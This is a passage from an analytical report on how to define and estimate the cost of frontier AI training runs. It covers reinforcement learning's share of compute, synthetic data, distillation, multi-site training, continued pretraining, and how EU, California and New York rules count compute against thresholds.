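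The table's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic's total for the first nine months comes from the investment research firm Sacra.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
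|---|---|---|
| 2023 | not given | $433 million |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | $50 billion (planned for the year) | $18.8 billion (January to September) |

All of these totals include the cost of serving customers as well as R&D. Epoch AI found that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, which would put R&D at roughly $8 billion of the $16.3 billion.

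The two companies also count compute spending differently. When customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic pays for the computing. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the computing Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in Microsoft products. Epoch AI estimates that counting such arrangements differently could change its compute figure for either company by 10–25%.

A bigger bill also doesn't always mean proportionately more computing. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second. That total included $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost significantly more than the same computing under multi-year contracts. A company that rents chips at short notice for a large run could therefore pass a dollar milestone partly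 because it paid a premium.

### How Anthropic divides its compute

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to R&D, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. OpenAI had reached an even split between the two the year before.

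The filing can be used to estimate roughly what share a single run takes. If serving customers took just under a third of the compute bill, R&D may have taken about $6 billion in half a year. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $140 million, so a typical one would account for about 2% of that R&D compute. Low chip utilisation in RL would raise the share, and Anthropic's largest models may have used well over 10^26 FLOP. But a run that cost three times as much would still account for only about 7%, slightly below the estimate for GPT-4.5.

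The second publication, the set of measurements from September 2026, includes compute allocation. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) explains that Anthropic tracks this allocation because compute is the main input to AI and how a developer divides it shows where it is concentrating its efforts. Anthropic also called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

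EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports Anthropic's estimate that, in the week of 13–20 July, safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute and research driven by AI took about 12%. Neither number is the share that went to final training runs. A single week would also be a poor basis for estimating that share, because a large pretraining run lasts for months and would dominate some weeks and be absent from others. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies agree to pace development, and it plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. Repeated measurements would be much more useful to forecasters than this first one if they separated final runs from other R&D.

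### Whether the share is stable

Spending on final training runs could be a small share of R&D compute spending and still be useful for estimating it, provided the share stayed stable. If the share were always 10%, $1 billion spent on final runs would imply $10 billion spent on R&D compute, and the two would grow at the same rate. A forecaster could track whichever was easier to estimate. But if the share fell from 10% to 5% while R&D compute spending quadrupled, spending on final runs would only double, and a forecaster who tracked only final runs would underestimate the growth in R&D compute spending.

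There is no good evidence yet that the share is stable. Denain and Wu cover only one period for each company, so their figures can't show a trend. In their data, the share was below a quarter at companies of very different sizes, but MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's.

Indirect evidence suggests that final training runs take a shrinking share of OpenAI's compute spending. R&D fell from about three-quarters of that spending in 2024 to about half in 2025, and the largest run's share of R&D probably fell too. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though R&D spending rose. If it also cost less in dollars, its final run took under 5% of R&D compute spending, compared with about 8% for GPT-4.5.

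AI's growing role in research could lower the share further. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes a company's researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy more R&D compute, because they need it to test their ideas. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes the workforce four times as productive, progress speeds up only 2.1-fold with the same compute, but fourfold if compute also quadruples. A company that expands its experiments for this reason will devote a smaller share of its compute spending to final runs, unless spending on those runs grows as fast.

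One very large run could temporarily push the share up again. If Anthropic's postponed pretraining run costs the $2.1 billion that Nesov's guess implies, that will equal more than a fifth of what the company spent on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. Runs of that size come at irregular intervals, so the share could swing from year to year even if a company doesn't change how it does research.

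## Which training counts as part of one run

Denain and Wu's shares depend on what they counted as part of a final run. They included the pretraining and post-training of each released model. When a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, they counted the base model's training only once. Another forecaster could leave out post-training, or add the cost of training data generated by other models, and get a very different cost for the same model.

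A hypothetical model family shows how much the cost of a run can vary with which training is counted. Suppose a developer pretrains one base model and uses RL to turn it into two products, a flagship and a coding model. It then distils the flagship into a small model that is cheap to run. The costs below assume H100 chips at $2 an hour, with 40% utilisation in ordinary training and 10% in any step where a model generates text.

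| Step | FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An older model writes synthetic training data | 5 × 10^24 | $28 million |
| Pretraining of the base model | 5 × 10^25 | $70 million |
| RL for the flagship | 5 × 10^25 | $281 million |
| RL for the coding model | 2.5 × 10^25 | $140 million |
| The flagship generates outputs for the small model to learn from | 10^24 | $6 million |
| Training of the small model | 5 × 10^24 | $7 million |
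| Total | 1.36 × 10^26 | $532 million |

### The base model

The narrowest definition counts only pretraining, which costs $70 million here. *Training Compute Thresholds* defended this definition in 2024, citing its match with scaling laws. It noted that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14%, except for one small robotics model. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same base model many times, so including fine-tuning would mean redoing the count for each version.

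The last of these points still holds, but the one about size fails for a model family like the one in the table, where the flagship's RL uses as many FLOP as its pretraining and costs four times as much.

Even the start of pretraining can be unclear. A developer may start from the parameters of an older model, or merge the parameters of several. A wide definition adds the cost of training those older models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act, developers should include the compute used to train them. Anyone adding up a company's runs would then count the older model twice, once on its own and once as part of its successor.

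### Why RL separates dollars from FLOP

Adding RL brings the flagship's training compute to 10^26 FLOP and its cost to about $350 million. The same compute would have cost about $140 million if the developer had used it all for pretraining.

RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. In pretraining the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In RL the model must first write its own attempts, one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory for each new token. Fetching them takes longer than the arithmetic, so much of the chip sits idle. Engineers reduce the waste by generating many attempts side by side, but some attempts run far longer than others and hold up the rest. Training a coding agent adds waiting, because the agent calls software tools and needs their results before it can continue. *Introducing Composer 2.5*,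 from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a model that can make hundreds of these tool calls in one task.

If s is the share of FLOP that goes to RL, the effect on cost is:

cost = cost of the same FLOP in pretraining × [(1 − s) + s × (pretraining utilisation ÷ RL utilisation)]

If half the FLOP go to RL, and utilisation is 40% in pretraining and 10% in RL, the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. Even if RL takes only a fifth as many FLOP as pretraining, it costs four-fifths as much at these rates.

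RL utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. Denain and Wu give one range for it in their main text and another in their appendix, and the table applies both to a run of 10^26 FLOP, half of which is RL.

| RL utilisation | Cost of the run | RL's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (top of the main-text range) | $211 million | 67% |
| 10% (middle of the main-text range, top of the appendix range) | $351 million | 80% |
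| 5% (bottom of the main-text range) | $632 million | 89% |
| 3.2% (middle of the appendix range) | $958 million | 93% |
| 1% (bottom of the appendix range) | $2.9 billion | 98% |

The midpoint of each range is its geometric mean, which suits the distribution that Denain and Wu used. Moving from one range to the other nearly triples the cost, and below 3% utilisation the run passes the billion-dollar milestone. A forecaster who knows only that a model took 10^26 FLOP therefore can't tell whether it cost $140 million or more than $1 billion. They also need either the chip-hours or both the share of the work that was RL and how efficiently the chips did it.

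A strict definition of a run that covered only the operations that update the model's parameters would leave out most of the cost of RL, because generating attempts takes most of the chip time. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If generation runs at 5% utilisation, the training step runs at 40%, and the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP but almost three-quarters of the chip time. If the developer instead discards three out of four attempts, generation takes about 91% of the time, and average utilisation falls to 8%.

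Using a lower-precision number format can reduce the cost of a run. Chips process 8-bit numbers faster than the 16-bit numbers that developers more often use in training. Denain and Wu assumed a peak speed about 50% higher for MiniMax-M2, the only model in their sample that used the 8-bit format. At that speed, 10^26 FLOP of pretraining would cost $92 million instead of $140 million. The European Commission wants developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, which is simple but makes the FLOP total a less accurate guide to cost.

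### How large RL has become

The evidence on RL's share is patchy, and the figures vary widely between models. Olmo 3's 8% of chip-hours, which includes preference tuning, is at the low end. In a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI judged that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o.

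The same article put growth in reasoning-training compute at about tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. If RL starts at 10% of pretraining compute, a single tenfold increase makes it as large as pretraining. Its growth must then slow sharply, because once RL takes half of a training budget, it can't grow tenfold unless the budget grows several times over.

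Composer 2.5 is well past that point. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and reports that 85% of the model's compute went to additional training and RL. If the other 15% is Moonshot's training of the base model, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot did. The 85% includes training other than RL, such as continued pretraining on code, so RL's share is lower. The figure also comes from a company that specialises in one kind of task and didn't need to pretrain a model itself.

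OpenAI seems to have relied on RL for a long period too. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all came from the GPT-4o base model, and post-training produced 18 months of gains. Epoch AI called GPT-4o its best guess for the base model of o1. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same shift across the industry. OpenAI increased pretraining compute a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. It used another ten times more for GPT-4.5 but soon retired that model, and developers turned to RL on top of existing models.

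RL's share may not keep rising. SemiAnalysis also reported that OpenAI had fixed its problems with pretraining, and Anthropic's postponed run shows that a leading company still plans large pretraining runs. If a developer spends heavily on a new base model and then does several rounds of RL on it, RL's share will be low at first and high later. Forecasters who convert FLOP to dollars need an estimate of RL's share for the particular model, since an industry average could be far off.

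### Training data written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on text generated by another model. The narrow definition of a run excludes the cost of generating that text, while a wide one adds $28 million to the flagship's cost, for a total of $379 million.

Generating synthetic data usually adds modestly to the cost of a training run, but it can add a lot. Epoch AI cites phi-4, a small model for which generation took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget, and calls it a fairly extreme case. If generation ran at 10% utilisation and training at 40%, the quarter of the FLOP spent on generation would have cost more than the three-quarters spent on training.

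The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. It exempts public data because nobody may be able to tell which public text is synthetic. Two developers could therefore train on the same synthetic text and report different totals because one of them got it from a public website. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. It can leave out the compute for failed experiments whose results it discarded.

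Developers now use models to do more than write training text, which makes it hard to decide how much of this work to count as part of a run. According to Epoch AI, Moonshot used models to create practice environments for Kimi K2's post-training, complete with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Other developers use models to judge the quality of existing data, filter it, or add worked steps to mathematics problems. A wide definition could include all of this. But a company can use the same environments or filtered documents for many models. Charging the full cost to each model would count it several times, while charging it all to the first would make later ones look cheap.

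### Distillation into smaller models

In the example, the small model costs $7 million to train. Adding the cost of the outputs that the flagship generated for it brings the total to $13 million, and adding the cost of making the flagship brings it to $392 million. Any of the three could reasonably be called the cost of the small model, and the largest is 56 times the smallest.

The teacher's cost matters because the student benefits indirectly from the teacher's training. In the strict form of distillation that Epoch AI describes, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token, which carry more information than finished text. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training would have missed about 97% of the compute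 behind it. Meta later trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models this way, using a larger model called Behemoth as the teacher.

The European Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train a teacher, which seems inconsistent with its rule on reused parameters. If the developer in the example made its small model by training a new network on the flagship's outputs, it could leave out the flagship's 10^26 FLOP, but it would have to include them if it started from a trimmed copy of the flagship's parameters, even though the two small models might perform equally well.

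Two practical reasons favor leaving the teacher out. The teacher already has its own entry in any list of runs, so counting it again under each student would badly inflate the total. It may also belong to another company. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by GPT-4o, and Microsoft could not know exactly what OpenAI had spent on that model. Leaving the teacher out matters little for a milestone about the most expensive run, because the teacher is likely to be more expensive than the student. It matters more to someone who wants to know how cheaply a company can build a capable model.

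### Several releases from one base

Double counting is worst when a model family is large. If each model in the example is assigned the full cost of everything it depends on, the flagship costs $379 million, the coding model $239 million and the small model $392 million. These add up to about $1.01 billion, although the developer spent $532 million.

Epoch AI counts base models in its database. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) therefore treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. This saves Epoch AI from tracking many variants, but Epoch AI acknowledges that some of them could be important in their own right and that a regulator might count each one. Its median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 uses this rule, and counting every variant would give a higher number.

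The European Commission also treats a family as one model, for a different purpose. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin when the large pretraining run starts and to include anything the same company later does to the model, even after release. Developers therefore need to track whether their cumulative total crosses the legal threshold. Under this approach, the synthetic data, the base and both rounds of RL in the example make up one model costing about $520 million. Four more rounds of RL as large as the coding model's would take it past $1 billion, though none would cost more than $140 million.

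Counting a base model and all later training on it as one run would be a strange way to date the milestone in a forecast. The date would depend on when a small addition pushed the total past the threshold, though the company might have paid for the base two years earlier. The total would also be a poor measure of how much money a company could commit to one project at one time, which was a large part of the milestone's original appeal. If SemiAnalysis is right about OpenAI's use of the GPT-4o base, this cumulative rule would count everything from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 series as a single run.

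Cursor built Composer 2.5 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but didn't pay for Moonshot's pretraining, so Cursor spent less on Composer 2.5 than all the training behind it cost. A milestone for how much companies are willing to spend should count only Cursor's spending. If the milestone is instead for how much training a capable model needs, it should include Moonshot's pretraining, but then Kimi K2.5 can't also be counted separately in the same total.

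### What the laws count

Lawmakers have already had to settle some of these questions. California and New York now use almost the same definition, while the European rules count more of the work surrounding training.

| | EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
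| Fine-tuning and RL | Included | Included | Included |
| Private synthetic data | Included, with discarded samples | Not mentioned in the definition | Not mentioned in the definition |
| Training of a distillation teacher | Excluded | Not mentioned in the definition | Not mentioned; the earlier text covered distilled models separately |
| Dollar threshold for compute | None | None | None; the earlier text had one |

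Above the EU threshold, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as testing and incident reports. The Act's preamble lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what to count. The European Commission thought a complete list impossible because methods change so quickly, so its guidelines set a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Besides a teacher's training, the exceptions include evaluations, exploratory research that only informed the staff, and the training of reward models, which grade a model's attempts during RL. For models below the systemic-risk level, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act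 means.

The European Commission uses a separate test when one company modifies another's model. According to its *General FAQ*, the modifier takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expected few companies to reach that level. Cursor's additional training, at nearly six times the base model's compute, would be far above it if Cursor measured its 85% in FLOP.

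SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. This definition may change. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update it, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

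New York lawmakers put dollar thresholds for compute into their law and then removed them. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the earlier text defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 operations and had a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds that the law applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total.

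The current text has none of these tests. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier model only by a threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

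The abandoned $100 million test shows how a fixed dollar threshold allows more compute over time. At the prices used here, 10^26 FLOP of pretraining costs $140 million, so at first the test would have excluded few models that passed the compute threshold. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, the same pretraining would cost less than $100 million after about 15 months, and the test would begin to exempt some of those models. A developer using the 8-bit format could have spent only $92 million, below the threshold from the start, while one that relied heavily on RL would have stayed above it for years.

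In the example family, the choice of boundary also determines whether the flagship meets the American definitions, which require more than 10^26 FLOP. Its pretraining and RL total exactly 10^26, so it falls just short, but counting its synthetic data would bring it to 1.05 × 10^26. The small model is far below 10^26 by itself. The earlier New York text would still have covered it if the flagship qualified as a frontier model, because the small model cost more than $5 million to train.

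A threshold can become outdated even when its definition is sound. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

### The argument for a wider count

The usual count of training compute adds pretraining to post-training. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, compared this sum with a threshold, and Epoch AI uses the same method for its own database. The method worked while pretraining took nearly all the compute, but Epoch AI objects that it covers a shrinking part of what makes models capable. It leaves out the training of a teacher model and, in the executive order's version, the generation of synthetic data. It also leaves out reward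 models, which a developer may train on millions of graded responses. OpenAI researchers credited much of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier".

The usual count does include RL. Adding up FLOP gives a FLOP of RL the same weight as a FLOP of pretraining. Pricing the run by the chip-hour corrects for the difference in cost between the two, but not for any difference in results.

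The obvious fix is to count more as part of the run. The European guidelines show that a regulator can write such a rule, at least for synthetic data and reused parameters, and a developer with good internal records could probably follow it. But the broader total is harder to measure. The developer has to know how many samples its models generated, including those it discarded, as well as which models generated them and which later models used them. It must also estimate the total before pretraining starts, when it may not have decided how much RL to do. The European Commission allows for this by accepting estimates within 30% of the true figure. Outsiders don't have these records, so they would have to guess about synthetic data as well as RL.

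Counting more of the training would not make the total a precise guide to capability either. Epoch AI noted that distillation can involve several teachers, or a model that teaches itself, and that the value of RL may depend on the strength of both the base model and the reward model. Nobody yet knows how to weigh these uses of compute against each other. Epoch AI still saw advantages in compute measures, because developers allocate compute before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures allow comparisons between companies.

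For a dollar milestone, whether to count RL and teacher models matters far more than whether to count synthetic data. Leaving RL out of the example flagship cuts its price by 80%. Adding the teacher raises the small model's price thirtyfold, even if that price already includes generating the outputs the small model learned from. Adding synthetic data raises the flagship's price by only 8%, much less than the uncertainty in any outside estimate of chip prices or utilisation. Forecasters should settle how to treat RL, teachers and shared bases before they decide how to treat synthetic data, unless a developer relies on synthetic data as heavily as Microsoft did for phi-4.

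## Training across several data centres and training that continues after release

After deciding which stages to count, forecasters still need to know where a run takes place and when it ends. Both used to be easy to determine because a developer trained a model in one building for a few months and then stopped. Developers can now split a run across several sites, and the leading ones seem to keep training a base model after releasing it.

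### Why the chips need fast links

Training proceeds in steps. Groups of chips hold identical copies of the model, and in each step every group processes a different part of the batch and calculates a small change for each parameter. The groups then average their changes and apply the result, so the copies stay identical. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide each copy among the chips in a group. Those chips need to be close together because they exchange intermediate results many times within a step.

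Groups of chips in different buildings exchange data less often, but in large amounts. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, the change to each parameter takes two bytes, and each step needs ten seconds of computing. Every site must then send 800 gigabytes per step. A link of 640 gigabits per second takes ten seconds to carry that, so the chips would be idle half the time. A link ten times as fast would cut the wait to one second, about 9% of the total time. Engineers can shorten the wait by sending the first changes while the chips calculate the rest.

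Some developers have network links fast enough to synchronise distant sites at every training step. Google trained Gemini Ultra this way in 2023, on TPUs in several data centres. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its staff said they had pretrained it in several data centres at once. Leading developers seem not to have published how much efficiency they lose by splitting training across sites.

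### Letting sites work alone

The other approach is to synchronise less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), in 2023. All sites start from the same parameters, and each trains its own copy on its own share of the data for a set number of steps. The sites then compare their parameters with the shared starting point and average the differences:

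new shared parameters = old shared parameters + step size × average of (each site's parameters − old shared parameters)

The software usually also carries over part of the change from the previous merge, and then every site continues from the new shared parameters. If the sites in the example merged every 100 steps, they would compute for 1,000 seconds and exchange data for ten, so the chips would be idle only 1% of the time. But the copies drift apart between merges, and their average may be worse than a model that the sites kept synchronised throughout.

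*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured this trade-off on a small language model. The table gives the model's perplexity (lower is better) and the total data sent and received by two or four groups of chips. The last row is the paper's new method.

| Method | Perplexity, two groups | Data, two groups | Perplexity, four groups | Data, four groups |
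|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronise every step | 34.13 | 200,000 GB | 34.12 | 300,000 GB |
| DiLoCo, merge every 128 steps | 35.35 | 94 GB | 33.33 | 141 GB |
| DiLoCo, merge every 512 steps | 36.37 | 23.6 GB | 35.99 | 35.5 GB |
| New method, merge every 128 steps | 35.48 | 6.7 GB | 35.48 | 16.8 GB |

With two groups, DiLoCo raised perplexity by 3.6% at the shorter interval and 6.6% at the longer one. With four groups, the shorter interval gave a slightly better model than constant synchronising, so chance may explain some of the differences. Merging every 128 steps should cut data traffic about 128-fold, but the reported reduction is more than 2,000-fold, so the two totals probably differ in some other way too.

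In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect tried the approach on a larger model, with 10 billion parameters. It trained the model on a trillion tokens using chips on three continents, and kept the chips computing 83–96% of the time. By the usual rule, the run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26.

Results at small scale may understate how well these methods would work in a frontier run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a review of the governance problems such training poses, cites work by Zachary Charles and colleagues in which DiLoCo became more effective as models grew and in some settings beat ordinary training. The review adds that DiLoCo-style methods still work when only some sites can take part in a merge, which helps when connections are unreliable. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a version for models of more than 100 billion parameters on clusters joined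 by slow connections. A developer whose largest site is too small for a planned run now has two ways to spread it across several sites, though none of this shows that a leading developer has used DiLoCo for a flagship model.

### What the size of a site can show

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a data centre holds from overhead photographs, so they often use the largest site to estimate the largest training run. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* forecast that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips in 2026. It estimated that the site would cost $22–35 billion to build and could train a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. At the $2 per H100-hour used earlier, that run would cost $5.6 billion.

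This is an estimate of what would fit in the building, and a developer may use much less. Nesov's guess for the pretraining of Anthropic's Fable 5.0 is less than a tenth as large. In the backslashN thread, he halved his estimate of the computing power used for Anthropic's Opus 4.x models, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, after Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

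An estimate based on one site can also be too low. Suppose a developer trains a model for 60 days at three sites, each with 100,000 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, the run uses 432 million chip-hours and costs $864 million, but an analyst who knows about only one site would estimate $288 million. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 could be too low for this reason, since it is based partly on images of a single site in Arizona.

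RL makes the problem worse. The chips that generate attempts only need to receive updated parameters from time to time and send back the results, so a developer can use spare chips anywhere, including at sites too poorly connected for pretraining.

According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since xAI's Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. That is about 3.3-fold growth a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If these rates continue, the largest site will hold a growing share of the world's AI computing power, and fewer developers will need to split a run across sites for lack of room. The trend is most useful to forecasters as a guide to how large a run at one site could be.

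The dollar cost of such a run is still just as well defined. A forecaster with access to a developer's records could multiply the chip-hours at each site by the local price and add up the results. The total would include any chip time that the developer lost by splitting the run. If the three sites in the example lost 15% of their chip time waiting for each other, a model that would otherwise have cost $864 million would cost about $1.02 billion. It would pass the billion-dollar milestone because of slow links, without being any more capable.

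### Training a model that is already on sale

Deciding when a run ends is harder. In continued pretraining, a developer trains an existing base model on more text, for instance to add recent information or more computer code. The developer can then repeat RL and sell the result as a new version. This costs much less than starting again, but returns diminish. For a given amount of compute, there is an optimal balance between a model's size and the number of tokens it is trained on, and continued pretraining adds tokens without making the model larger. Researchers call a model "overtrained" if it has been trained on far more tokens than is optimal for its size. Developers may still want such a model, because it costs less to run than a larger one of the same quality.

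OpenAI and Anthropic reveal less than Cursor does about which base models they build on. OpenAI keeps secret exactly how its models are related, but the best guess in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, an outside analysis from the AI Futures Project, is that most are modifications of one another, built on a few base models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5.

OpenAI and Anthropic provided better evidence in late 2026, when they published the pretraining loss of their past models. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a text (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) gave OpenAI's figures, measured on a sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures.

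Because pretraining loss leaves out RL, it helps show which models share a base. If two releases have the same loss, the developer may have changed only the post-training. If the loss falls, the developer has either trained the old base further or made a new one. The table gives losses listed in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two companies' numbers are not comparable.

| Models | Disclosed: pretraining loss | Inferred: how the models are related |
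|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1, o3 | 0.904, 0.904, 0.902 | One base, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 for all three | The equal figures suggest one base with new post-training |
| Fable 5, 5.1, 5.2 | 0.250, 0.248, 0.237 | Nesov guesses that 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more pretraining |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | Nesov thinks it benefited from newer pretraining methods, and that Opus 5.0 may be an earlier stage of the same model |
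| Anthropic's unreleased model of November 2026 | 0.225 | Nesov thinks it may come from a new pretraining run |

The equal losses are the strongest evidence in the table. Three releases over eight months would be unlikely to have the same loss to three decimal places if Anthropic had pretrained each from scratch. The match suggests repeated post-training, but it doesn't show that the company continued pretraining between releases.

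The evidence for continued pretraining is weaker. In the backslashN thread, Nesov inferred from the two companies' curves that both are probably doing it. But the drop in loss from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, which he attributes to more training of an old base, is more than twice the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which he attributes to newer methods. His reading is still plausible, because Opus models are smaller than Fable models, and a smaller model would normally have a higher loss unless it was trained with better methods. The loss figures alone aren't enough to confirm it. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP, which would help show how much compute went into each improvement.

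Outside analysts have also used dates to infer which models came from the same training run. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two unnamed internal models on a chart of capability scores for Anthropic's models each shared a date with a public model, and took each pair to be different checkpoints, or saved copies, from the same pretraining run. That would fit with continued training, but a shared date is weak evidence by itself.

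*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, takes the idea much further. In its January 2027 chapter, an imaginary company called OpenBrain trains its model Agent-2 almost continuously, using RL on a growing set of games, coding challenges and research tasks. It updates the parameters every day with data that the previous day's version generated. Anthropic's releases have been much further apart, with Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, although a company could update an internal model more often than it releases one. A model like Agent-2 would have no final cost until its developer retired it, so the natural measure would be how much the company spends on it each month.

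### Where to stop counting

Training can complicate a milestone even if it doesn't continue daily. In this hypothetical timeline, a developer pretrains one base model and then sells four versions of it.

| Period | Work | Cost | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2027 | Pretraining of a new base model | $400 million | $400 million |
| April–May 2027 | RL, then release of version 1.0 | $250 million | $650 million |
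| July–August 2027 | More RL, then release of version 1.1 | $150 million | $800 million |
| October–December 2027 | Continued pretraining and RL, then release of version 1.2 | $250 million | $1.05 billion |
| February–April 2028 | Continued pretraining and RL, then release of version 1.3 | $250 million | $1.3 billion |

The run costs $650 million if a forecaster stops counting at the first release, and $1.05 billion if the count continues until the end of 2027. The longer count changes the answer to "Will a training run cost $1 billion by the end of 2027?" from no to yes. Another forecaster might treat each version as a separate run and count only the work done since the previous version, in which case no run costs more than $650 million.

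Counting costs only up to the first release gives a figure that never changes afterwards and stays close to what the company committed to one project at one time. But developers now use some models internally long before the public can. According to 机器之心, Kaplan confirmed that the model with the lowest loss on Anthropic's chart is the strongest one the company has deployed internally, and Anthropic had not released it by early December. A forecaster would have to decide whether internal use counts as a release. If it doesn't, a company could spend well over $1 billion training a model for its own researchers without completing a run under this definition.

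A fixed period, such as the first twelve months after pretraining starts, would avoid that problem and give $1.05 billion in the example. However, it would combine several rounds of training that the company may have approved separately, and outsiders would need to know when pretraining began.

### New base models still have a beginning

One can object that all this affects only the later stages of training, because developers still start new base models at identifiable times. Anthropic could hardly have postponed its next pretraining run from November to January if pretraining never stopped. Developers also usually have to start again when they want a larger model, because continued pretraining normally keeps the number of parameters fixed. Nesov links the size of flagship models to the memory of the machines that serve them, which would give developers a reason to pretrain a larger base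 model with each new generation of hardware.

Cotra and Denain report that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, Mowshowitz saw little difference between the pretraining of GPT-4 and that of GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a clear improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. This offers some support for the idea that OpenAI reused old base models and then introduced new ones, since that would produce roughly this pattern. Mowshowitz notes that the test sample was small and that OpenAI had changed how it divides text into tokens, so the exact shape of the curve may be misleading.

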